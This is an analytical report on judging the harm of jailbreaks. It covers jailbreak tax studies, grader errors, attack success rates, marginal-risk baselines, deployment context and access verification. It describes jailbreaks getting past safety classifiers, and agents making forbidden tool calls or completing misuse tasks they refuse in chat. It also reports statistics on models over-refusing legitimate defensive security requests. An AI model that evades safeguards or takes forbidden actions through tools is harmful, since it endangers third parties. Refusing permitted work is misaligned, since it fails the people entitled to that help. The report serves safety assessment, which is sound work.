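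In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the jailbreak tax shrinks as models improve, so it offers less reassurance about more capable models. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks that mostly test biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real products. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

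The results don't contradict those of Nikolić and colleagues, who tested older and mostly weaker models. Zhu and colleagues trace much of the difference to whether a model can understand a question that a jailbreak has disguised. The Opus models usually could, but Haiku 4.5 often couldn't.

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore do better by jailbreaking a strong model than by using a weaker one that answers freely, so the weaker model may be only a partial substitute.

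Better safeguards may not force attackers to use clumsier jailbreaks that spoil the answers. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, the same attack got between 92% and 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers.

Anthropic was testing its own models, but the finding is easier to believe because it is awkward for the company. The method somewhat favored the attacker, because the team tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the best result. A real attacker has no answer key to show which way worked best. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor substitute for a long procedure that one mistake can ruin.

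The tax was higher on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful, the average loss on an agentic task was 40%. A jailbroken model may thus answer questions nearly as well as before but do noticeably worse on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, but someone assessing a particular jailbreak can still measure how much it reduces the model's performance.

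### Can graders recognise a useful answer?

Nikolić and Zhu could mark their models' answers against a key. Most forbidden requests have no such key, so tests depend on automatic graders, which are usually language models. Researchers validate these graders against human labels, but Mu calls a match "agreement" rather than correctness because people also make labelling mistakes.

A grader can be useless despite a high rate of agreement with a reference grader. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same responses and instructions to eight graders. Some of the smaller ones labelled compliant answers as evasive. One found no compliant answers among 900 responses, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them. This is possible when most responses aren't compliant, because a grader can be right about those and miss every compliant one. On the main sets of responses,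 the choice of grader changed the reported rate of compliance by a factor of 22 to 25. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the grader put in each class, which requires no extra grading and lets readers see when a class is empty.

Other graders err in the opposite direction. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models. Averaged over different attacks and models, the graders did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because the researchers used only responses that another automatic grader had already marked as harmful, so the result understates how well graders do on an ordinary batch with many plain refusals. But an attack success rate counts the responses that a grader marks as harmful, so mistakes about them directly affect the published rate.

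The same study found that part of some attacks' apparent success comes from grader errors. An attack that produces thousands of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select a response that the grader scored too highly. The human labels don't show whether a response was useful either, because the labellers counted any response that tried to comply as harmful, even if its instructions would have failed.

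Wu and colleagues tested whether graders notice false information. They collected 154 answers from models that had chosen to sound harmful while deliberately getting things wrong. Five existing grading methods accepted between 57% and 96% of these as successful jailbreaks, and the highest figure belonged to StrongREJECT's method. Wu and colleagues' own grader breaks an answer into steps, looks each one up on the web, and checks that the steps come in a workable order. It still accepted 42%. (Nobody separately confirmed that every answer was wrong, so the true error rates may be a little lower.)

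The team then applied its grader to answers that four public datasets list as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 in one dataset, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of the 77 in the fourth. The rejections don't prove that those labels are wrong. A spot check also found that the new grader could pass instructions too vague to follow.

Two other studies had similar results. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) reports that widely used grading methods based on GPT-4 overstate attack success rates by 27% on average. In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) split each forbidden question into smaller ones and graded the answers to those separately. For every attack they tested, at most a quarter of the counted successes were complete answers. The rest were partial answers, which can still help someone who already knows most of the steps.

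An assessor can't correct for all this by taking a fixed percentage off every published rate, because the errors vary too much. FAR.AI's graders, for example, flagged only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes in a check against 600 human labels, but they missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the leaderboard may understate the number of working jailbreaks. Each grader needs its own check, on responses from the same kinds of attacks and models as the test it is grading.

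### Reading an attack success rate

Even with a perfect grader, the rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose that each try at a request has a probability p of success and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They also gave the small model Llama 2 each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. Their stricter grader marked at least one answer as successful for half of the requests.

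The claim that this approach needs no guesses about attackers is true only for a single recorded answer. An attack success rate always depends on assumptions about the attacker, even if the researchers never describe one. For example, the number of tries is an assumption about the attacker's patience.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. They define that probability by what counts as success, which requests an attacker might make, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if the tests measure them accurately. Otherwise, they argue, the comparison is like judging a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three. When Nguyen and colleagues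 changed how many answers two attacks could collect and how one of them searched, the attack that had led by 32 percentage points fell behind by 50.

A developer can check whether its safeguards have got worse since last month by running the same attacks on both versions, with the same number of tries and the same grader. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new Fable 5 classifier is useful in this way. If people have checked the answers, a high success rate for the attacks is also good evidence that the developer isn't enforcing its own rules. A low rate is weaker evidence of safety, because an attacker may use a method that the test left out.

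A developer can also easily lower the jailbreak success rate by making a model less useful. Maple and colleagues note that a system that does nothing is trivially safe, and that a developer could train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Evaluations should therefore report the success rate alongside how many legitimate requests the safeguards block.

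No attack success rate can support an estimate of damage. A model that answers 40% of forbidden requests, all about picking locks, may well be less dangerous than one that answers 2%, all about nerve agents. Reporting each hazard separately, as Maple and colleagues do, helps with that problem, but it doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the instructions or whether they needed the model to get them.

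## Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to existing sources

Some people judge a jailbreak by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing sources already pose. On this view, a jailbreak that gets a model to explain lock-picking does almost no harm if a burglar could have learned as much from a library book, however fully the model answered. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to judge marginal risk, though it concerns the danger added by open-weight models rather than by jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use or take it back, and critics feared that this would help criminals. Kapoor and colleagues argued that the danger depends on what the same criminals could already do with closed models, or with older technology such as web search.

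The idea spread quickly. Within a year, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific survey by a large international group of experts, described a high-level consensus that assessors should judge the risks of openness by what it adds to existing sources. Part of the appeal is that comparing two tools is easier than estimating the total risk from a model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are too rare, and depend too much on circumstances, for anyone to estimate that total reliably.

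### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from threat modelling in computer security. For each kind of misuse, the assessor works through six steps:

1. **Specify the threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already stops it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
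4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Consider how defenders could adapt, including by using the models themselves.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what has to stay true for the conclusion to hold.

Marginal risk can be low for two reasons. The attacker may already be able to get the same help elsewhere, as when a model repeats what is on Wikipedia. Or the attack may fail even with the model's help. For example, a phishing email written by a model still has to get past the filters that catch phishing emails written by people.

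The added risk can also be high when the model produces no new kind of material. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which could overwhelm the police by volume alone. An assessor who checks only whether similar material already exists would miss this risk.

### Why two similar cases came out differently

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for making fake sexual images of real people without their consent.

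Older tools existed in both cases, so availability alone can't explain the difference. Attackers had long used automated programs to find software flaws, and people had long used Photoshop to fake sexual images. A bot on the messaging app Telegram had used cruder face-swapping methods to produce more than 100,000 such images of women.

But once someone had adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could use it to make the images, and some of these models run on a phone. There were already several documented incidents with real victims. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws.

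The tools also differed in how much they helped defenders. A company can run the same flaw-finding tool on its own software and fix what it finds before an attacker finds it too. Having an image generator doesn't protect someone whose face appears in a fake image. Websites can remove the images and the specially adapted models, but people can keep sharing both privately.

Kapoor and colleagues reached their conclusion about software flaws in February 2024. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos is far more capable than any model of that time, so those assumptions need checking again before anyone reuses the conclusion. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to trusted defenders looks like an attempt to preserve their better access.

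### What earlier studies had left out

The team also chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Six were incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated child abuse material by Thiel and colleagues, who had measured how common photorealistic versions already were on the forums where people shared such material (under 1%).

The comparisons were often incomplete. Musser's study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it didn't cover the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense. Gopal and colleagues' study of pandemic pathogens did not compare open models with the internet or with jailbroken closed models.

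Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete study isn't necessarily a flawed one. They had looked at only one study per topic and hadn't required it to compare open models with anything. Their audit shows that there was little evidence of marginal risk in early 2024, not that the risk was low. Similarly, if nobody has tested what a jailbreak adds, an assessor can't conclude that it adds nothing.

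Most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against a baseline, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

### From open models to jailbreaks

Much of the method carries over. The assessor still has to specify an attacker, and the existing defences now include the developer's own monitoring and account bans. Evidence of marginal risk would come from giving the jailbroken model and the baseline the same tasks. (One of the severity scales published in 2026 scores the result as "capability gain".)

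The six steps fit jailbreaks less well in other places, because a jailbreak gets around the restrictions on a model that its developer still controls. Tse and colleagues note that an open-weight release makes a model available to every kind of actor at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams. A jailbreak is available only to people who know about it. If two researchers report a technique privately, they add almost no risk, but the same technique on a popular website might add a lot. The six steps don't cover how far a technique has spread, because anyone can download an open-weight model from the day of its release.

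A developer can also patch a jailbreak. When a company hosts its own model, it can fix the model for every user, whereas an improved version of an open-weight model helps only if people choose to install it, and the old copies keep working. So the harm from a jailbreak of a hosted model has a time limit, roughly:

added harm = added harm per day × days until the fix

Because a developer can patch a jailbreak, the step on ease of defence matters much more here than it does for open models, where Kapoor and colleagues often had to conclude that nobody could undo a release. But a patch can't take back instructions that someone has already copied, and it may miss a slightly different version of the jailbreak. The developer also can't start work on a patch until they learn of the jailbreak.

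A jailbreak of an open-weight model adds very little for somebody who can get and run a copy with the safeguards removed. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful training examples can undo the model's safety training, and a skilled team can then publish the stripped copy for anyone to download. Maple and colleagues list patchability among the things to weigh before publishing details of a weakness, and nobody can patch an open-weight model centrally. But because users can remove its safeguards altogether, its jailbreaks are not necessarily the most serious.

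The most capable models tend to be closed, so jailbreaking one may give an attacker more capability than any open-weight model would, at least until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

### The lock-picking example with numbers

Suppose that 100 people try to learn lock-picking in order to commit a burglary. With library books, 2 of them succeed. With the jailbroken model, 3 do. (These numbers, and all the others in this example, are invented.)

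The absolute increase is one burglar per 100 people who try, or one percentage point, and the relative increase is 50%. An assessor needs the absolute figure to estimate damage, because it can be multiplied by the number of people who try and by the harm each success does. The relative figure can be very large when hardly anyone succeeds with the baseline, and it is undefined if nobody does.

One extra success per 100 people may matter little or a great deal, depending on what they are trying to do. If they are attempting burglary, it means one more burgled house, but if they are trying to make a weapon that could kill thousands, it could mean thousands of deaths.

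So far the same 100 people try in both cases. But easier help may attract people who would never have opened the book. If N₀ people try with books and each has a probability p₀ of success, and N₁ people try with the model and each has a probability p₁, then:

extra successes = N₁p₁ − N₀p₀ = N₀(p₁ − p₀) + (N₁ − N₀)p₁

The first term on the right is the extra successes among people who would have tried anyway, and the second is the successes among newcomers. If the model draws in another 100 people who are as able as the original 100, there are 1 + 3 = 4 extra successes, and most of the added harm comes from people the original comparison left out.

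Newcomers may well be less committed, so the last row below supposes that only 1 in 100 of them succeeds.

| Situation | People who try | Successes | Success rate | Extra successes compared with books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books only | 100 | 2 | 2% | none |
| Jailbroken model, same people | 100 | 3 | 3% | 1 |
| Jailbroken model, 100 equally able newcomers | 200 | 6 | 3% | 4 |
| Jailbroken model, 100 less able newcomers | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2 |

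In the last row, the success rate is the same as with books, but there are twice as many burglars. A researcher who recruits volunteers and gives half of them the model can measure how the success rate changes, but not how many more people would try. That estimate has to come from another source, perhaps crime records or what is known about why people give up.

Small differences are also hard to detect. A trial with 100 people in each group could easily produce 2 successes in one group and 3 in the other even if the model made no difference. Researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that finds "no significant difference" may therefore be too small to rule out a 50% increase in the success rate.

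### Choosing the baseline

The 2 in 100 figure came from library books, and another baseline could give a different one. Each baseline also involves assumptions about the attacker.

The traditional baseline is a search engine. Under Amazon's safety framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, the test is whether a model gives help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". This assumes that the attacker can find the right pages, recognise the wrong ones and put the rest together. An expert can do that, but a novice often can't, so search results may be much less useful to a novice than they look to the expert writing the assessment. Using search alone as the baseline also assumes that the attacker has no other AI model, which becomes less plausible every year.

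Comparing the model with an expert forum makes sense when facts are easy to find and the hard part is working out what went wrong. A locksmith could tell a beginner why the pick keeps slipping, which a book can't. But the beginner has to ask strangers and wait for a reply, and somebody may ask whose lock it is. This baseline therefore assumes an attacker who doesn't mind drawing attention and experts willing to help.

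Anthropic's comparison in the Fable 5 dispute included a rival company's closed model. Williams and colleagues wrote about developers who might weaken their own safeguards because a competitor's are weak, but their conditions apply to jailbreaks too. Attackers must know that the other model will help them and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. If the rival model has its own safeguards, the comparison should also include the effort needed to get past them.

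They also doubt that a second model adds nothing once an attacker has the first, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either is alone. An assessor should therefore compare everything the attacker already has with all of that plus the jailbreak. If the assessor only tests the jailbroken model against each alternative separately, it may prove no better than any of them even though it adds something in combination. For example, a beginner with a book of diagrams and a chatbot that answers questions about them may do better than a beginner with either one.

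An open-weight model is the most durable baseline, because nobody can withdraw it. It also gives an attacker privacy, which a company's chatbot doesn't. But Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. An assessor who uses one of these models as the baseline assumes that the attacker has those resources, or has found a copy with its safeguards already removed and a service that will run it.

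OpenAI used two of these baselines before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares a worst-case version of gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. The o3 version served as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The worst-case gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models, and OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

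The open-weight comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, since the team hadn't given the rival models the same worst-case treatment. The o3 comparison may have made it look less dangerous than it was, because it assumes attackers have a perfect jailbreak for o3, one that takes no time and doesn't make the answers worse. Real attackers may have nothing as good.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about whether they use a baseline without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. Meta's 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, set an especially demanding test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". By that standard, a jailbreak would rarely matter if attackers had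 any workable substitute.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) leaves open whether the baseline should be fixed at a past date or move with the market. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. A moving baseline avoids this but keeps rising. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses the whole marginal-risk approach as a version of "everyone else is doing it".

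The threat model should mostly determine the baseline for judging a single jailbreak. The baseline is what the attacker would realistically use instead, which may be much worse than the best tool in existence. If that alternative is unclear, an assessor can report the result for two or three baselines and say which attacker each one fits.

### The case against over-blocking

Marginal risk also matters for judging safeguards. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, a refusal stops few of them, but it still blocks every legitimate user who has no better source or no time to look for one.

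*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse requests from people defending computer systems. It used 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. The three models studied, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, which sound nothing like an attack.

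Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the statements and repeated the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to be authorised, so a model may treat the claim as a warning sign.

The figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, and newer models may behave differently. The study contains no requests from real attackers. Campbell and colleagues argue that attackers can avoid refusals by using tools without safeguards, which is plausible, but they didn't measure how many do. Their results show that refusals hinder defenders, but not how much protection the refusals provided.

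The protection a safeguard provides equals the marginal risk of a jailbreak that defeats it, because both are the difference between what attackers achieve when the safeguard works and what they achieve when it fails. So anyone who thinks a jailbreak for lock-picking instructions does almost no harm should also think that refusing to give the instructions does almost no good, and that even a modest inconvenience to people locked out of their homes is a reason to stop refusing.

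Accepting one half of this position makes it hard to reject the other, unless the refusal is part of a safety margin like Fable 5's. In that case, blocking easy requests helps catch dangerous ones, so the safeguard is worth more than it would seem from any single harmless answer it blocks.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal risk against benefits, so the six steps can't be used to decide how much over-blocking is too much. Suppose that refusing to explain lock-picking prevents one burglary for every 10,000 honest people turned away. Many people would object to that tradeoff. If turning away 10,000 honest people with chemistry questions prevented one nerve-agent attack, most of them would accept it, and would probably accept blocking many more homework questions.

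## Judging a jailbreak by where the model is used

A developer turns away honest chemistry students only because its model can't tell them from poisoners. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that better training won't fix this, because the facts that make a request harmful usually lie outside the conversation. If they are right, an assessor judging a jailbreak has to know where people are using the model, as well as the prompt and the answer.

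### What a model can't see

A phishing email might warn somebody about a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment, as many genuine emails do. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email never receives. The only way to guarantee that a model refuses to write phishing emails is therefore to have it refuse to write any email.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later.

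None of this misuse requires a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, and they are concerned with the misuse that would remain. But their argument also affects how to judge a jailbreak's harm. If a jailbreak gets a model to write something openly described as a phishing email, the attacker has gained very little, since they could have asked for an urgent email about a deadline instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the output, such as in scanners that check incoming email.

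They allow a few exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so models should refuse to make it, and they put reproducing memorised copyrighted text in the same group. They originally also listed sexual images made without consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because users lose much less from that than from blocking all emails.

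The biology example holds up less well now than the others. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, cites a later study in which leading models had more tacit knowledge (practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out) than 94% of expert virologists. A model like that may help with the laboratory work too, although it still can't identify who is using it.

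The argument is also weaker for agents, because an agent that builds the fake web page, writes the email and sends it has much more of the plan in its context than a chatbot that only writes the email. An attacker can hide the plan by splitting the job between separate sessions, but then has to do more of the work.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe answered the essay in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with a number of the essay's points but argues that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model, and sometimes in the product or its surroundings. Choosing between them takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

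The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless. They also use "model property" differently from O'Keefe. They ask whether anyone can tell if a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, while O'Keefe asks whether the model is a sensible place for a safeguard. Both can be right about nude images. The harm depends on consent, which the model can't check, but a blanket refusal may still be worthwhile.

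Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against misuse to be mainly outside the model by default, with a short list of exceptions, while O'Keefe would decide case by case. His approach seems better suited to jailbreaks, because an assessor has to find out what a particular safeguard was preventing before concluding that its failure hardly matters.

### Model, product and system

Wang and colleagues, at the AI company Scale AI, divide a deployment into three layers:

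- A **model** is a neural network trained to behave in some way.
- A **product** is an application that puts the model to a particular use.
- A **system** is the product together with its surroundings, including its users, the monitoring and the engineers who look after it.

When an AI agent controls a building's doors, the product includes the command to unlock them, and the system includes the guard who confirms each request. So a jailbreak that works on the model may still fail in the product or the system. Conversely, Wang and colleagues warn that a safe model can become dangerous once a product connects it to a payment service or lets it run code.

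One proposal is for testers to work from a safety specification for each product, since content that suits a novelist's brainstorming tool may not suit a children's maths tutor. A description of a historical event may also be acceptable in writing but unacceptable as a realistic video. For an agent, even the safety of a single click can depend on the setting. Saving a password in the browser, for example, is fine on your own computer but a bad idea on a public one.

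A specification can be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that a company may profit from a chatbot that is addictive and bad for vulnerable users, and its specification might well permit such a chatbot. They therefore ask testers to look for harms the specification leaves out.

They also ask for realistic threat models that cover how many attackers there are and whether they can keep trying. Someone attacking a company's hosted model can't send endless undisguised requests, because the company may ban the attacker or fix the flaw. Someone attacking an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Many published tests assume neither kind of attacker and instead look for a single message that gets a forbidden answer, although models trained to resist such messages remain very vulnerable to longer conversations.

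### Which facts about a deployment matter

The user's age can decide whether an answer is a problem. A jailbreak that produces a violent scene is a serious fault in a maths tutor for children but hardly one in a novelist's writing tool. An adult researcher who gets the scene out of the tutor hasn't harmed a child, so the assessor also needs to judge whether a child would find the technique. A child is much more likely to find a simple change of wording than a technique that takes an afternoon of careful prompting.

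The user's aims matter for the many requests that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. Wybitul gives the example of a question about the proteins on the surface of a virus, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm. The only evidence available to the model is what the user types, and the user can lie.

An agent's tools and permissions limit what a jailbreak can do directly. Wang and colleagues imagine an agent that can create a sensitive image and send email. Creating and saving the image may be safe, and most emails are too, but sending that image to certain people would be harmful. If the agent had no permission to send email, the same jailbreak could do less damage.

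A product with memory carries information from one conversation into the next. Wang and colleagues warn that this may create weaknesses that single-message tests can't find. An attacker could presumably spread the preparation for a jailbreak over several days, so that no single conversation looks suspicious.

Monitoring helps because misuse is easier to recognise afterwards than to refuse in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and that an actual attack may show what the requests were for. The chance of a ban or prosecution may also deter some attackers. In 2024, however, Narayanan and Kapoor found little reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it.

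The protection from bans depends heavily on how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose that monitoring catches each harmful request with probability q and that the developer then bans the user for good. If the chances are independent, an attacker who needs k answers gets all of them with probability

(1 − q)^k

If q is 5% (an invented figure), someone who needs one answer succeeds 95% of the time, while someone who needs 50 succeeds about 8% of the time. Attackers can open new accounts, so the 8% figure is too low unless the developer also checks identities. Still, the calculation shows why Wang and colleagues think a model must refuse every time only when a single answer could do outsized harm. They argue that for most other misuse, banning the worst users and fixing new jailbreaks quickly can prevent much of the damage.

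### Who is asking, and under what authority

After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that its classifiers try to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
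| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A tester and a criminal may do the same things, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A jailbreak that unblocks this work is therefore harmless when an authorised tester uses it, but could be serious if anyone else does.

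Anthropic doesn't apply that reasoning to everything. It blocks the whole prohibited category for all Fable 5 users because attackers gain so much more from the techniques in it than defenders do, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them. The category that vulnerability finding falls into depends on what other models can do, so Anthropic needs a baseline for comparison as well as information about the user.

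Fable 5 can't verify a user's claim to have permission. Wybitul proposes that the provider check instead. Users would show identification for moderately risky topics and a professional certificate for the riskiest, and the system would refuse uncertain requests from anyone who hadn't done so.

This would also make it harder to get forbidden help by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions, since the system would restrict many of those questions. The burden might be small. Wybitul puts the price of an identity check at under $2 per user and estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

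One drawback is that the provider would hold records linking people's names to sensitive questions. Another is that researchers in some countries can't get the certificates. Jailbreaks would also still matter, because a system has to recognise that an answer is restricted before asking for credentials. Wybitul notes that providers sometimes use a less capable system for this so that it runs quickly, and that attackers can exploit the gap in capability between it and the main model.

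OpenAI and Anthropic now run programmes similar to the one Wybitul proposed. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for code demonstrating a published software flaw. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refuses, and the version for verified defenders writes the code. When the user asks the model to try the code on a live system, the version for verified defenders refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for specialised authorised work, complies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend it to be much more capable.

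Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, also has three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Individuals can join only the lowest tier, for defensive work. Organisations that do penetration testing can apply for the second, which allows up to 75 approved users. The third covers authorised tests of systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier in depth with the US government. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and physical damage.

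Under these programmes, the same code can be normal output on one account and the result of a jailbreak on another. The jailbreak lets somebody skip the identity check, so its harm depends on how many dangerous people the check would have stopped. Somebody who steals a verified account needs no jailbreak, which is presumably why both companies require extra login security from the people they approve.

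Verification also doesn't pass automatically to a verified company's customers. Anthropic will consider letting a security firm use the programme on a client's behalf if the client sees only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. This restriction seems sensible, because Anthropic has checked the firm but not its customers.

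Limiting a model to a narrow product can partly replace an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, business customers can use the less restricted Mythos 5 inside a tool that scans their own code and suggests patches. A jailbreak of that tool would be worrying mainly if it let a customer use the model for something else.

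### When the model acts

Recent tests of agents suggest a common problem is that a model may carry out a request it would refuse to discuss. The door example was based on the opposite assumption, that a jailbreak might produce forbidden text but not a forbidden action.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of the same requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One was an ordinary chat message. Another gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade, and asked it to use them. The third added pressure or jailbreak-style wording. The team then checked the models' tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as making a transfer without the required approval.

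| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe tool call with normal wording | Of those, unsafe tool call with jailbreak-style wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

The jailbreak-style wording made little or no difference for three of the five models, which had already made unsafe calls when someone simply gave them tools and asked. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because under normal wording it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

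The team also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to the level seen in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using any tool.

These are small and medium-sized open-weight models, so the percentages may not apply to the best commercial ones. The chat and tool versions also differed in wording, since the tool version named the tool to use. Instructions stressing safety sometimes helped a lot, reducing Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen still made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), whose method Gupta and colleagues adapted, reports 219 cases in which a model given similar instructions refused in words but still attempted the forbidden call.

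Older results support the same conclusion. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o completed about half of the harmful multi-step tasks in the *AgentHarm* test with no jailbreak. With a universal jailbreak, compliance rose to 73%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites another test in which attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but the model complied with 74% of direct requests when working as a browser agent.

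A tool call in a test does no damage, since no money moves and no grade changes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, came closer to measuring damage by running agents on real phones with commercial apps. They gave five models 50 misuse tasks in plain language, without a jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of them. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open-weight model, completed 39 and took 58 seconds per task on average, compared with 78 for a person.

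When the researchers asked GUI-Owl to judge whether instructions were harmful, it correctly identified 68.8% of the misuse, but it carried out almost all of the same instructions when they came as tasks.

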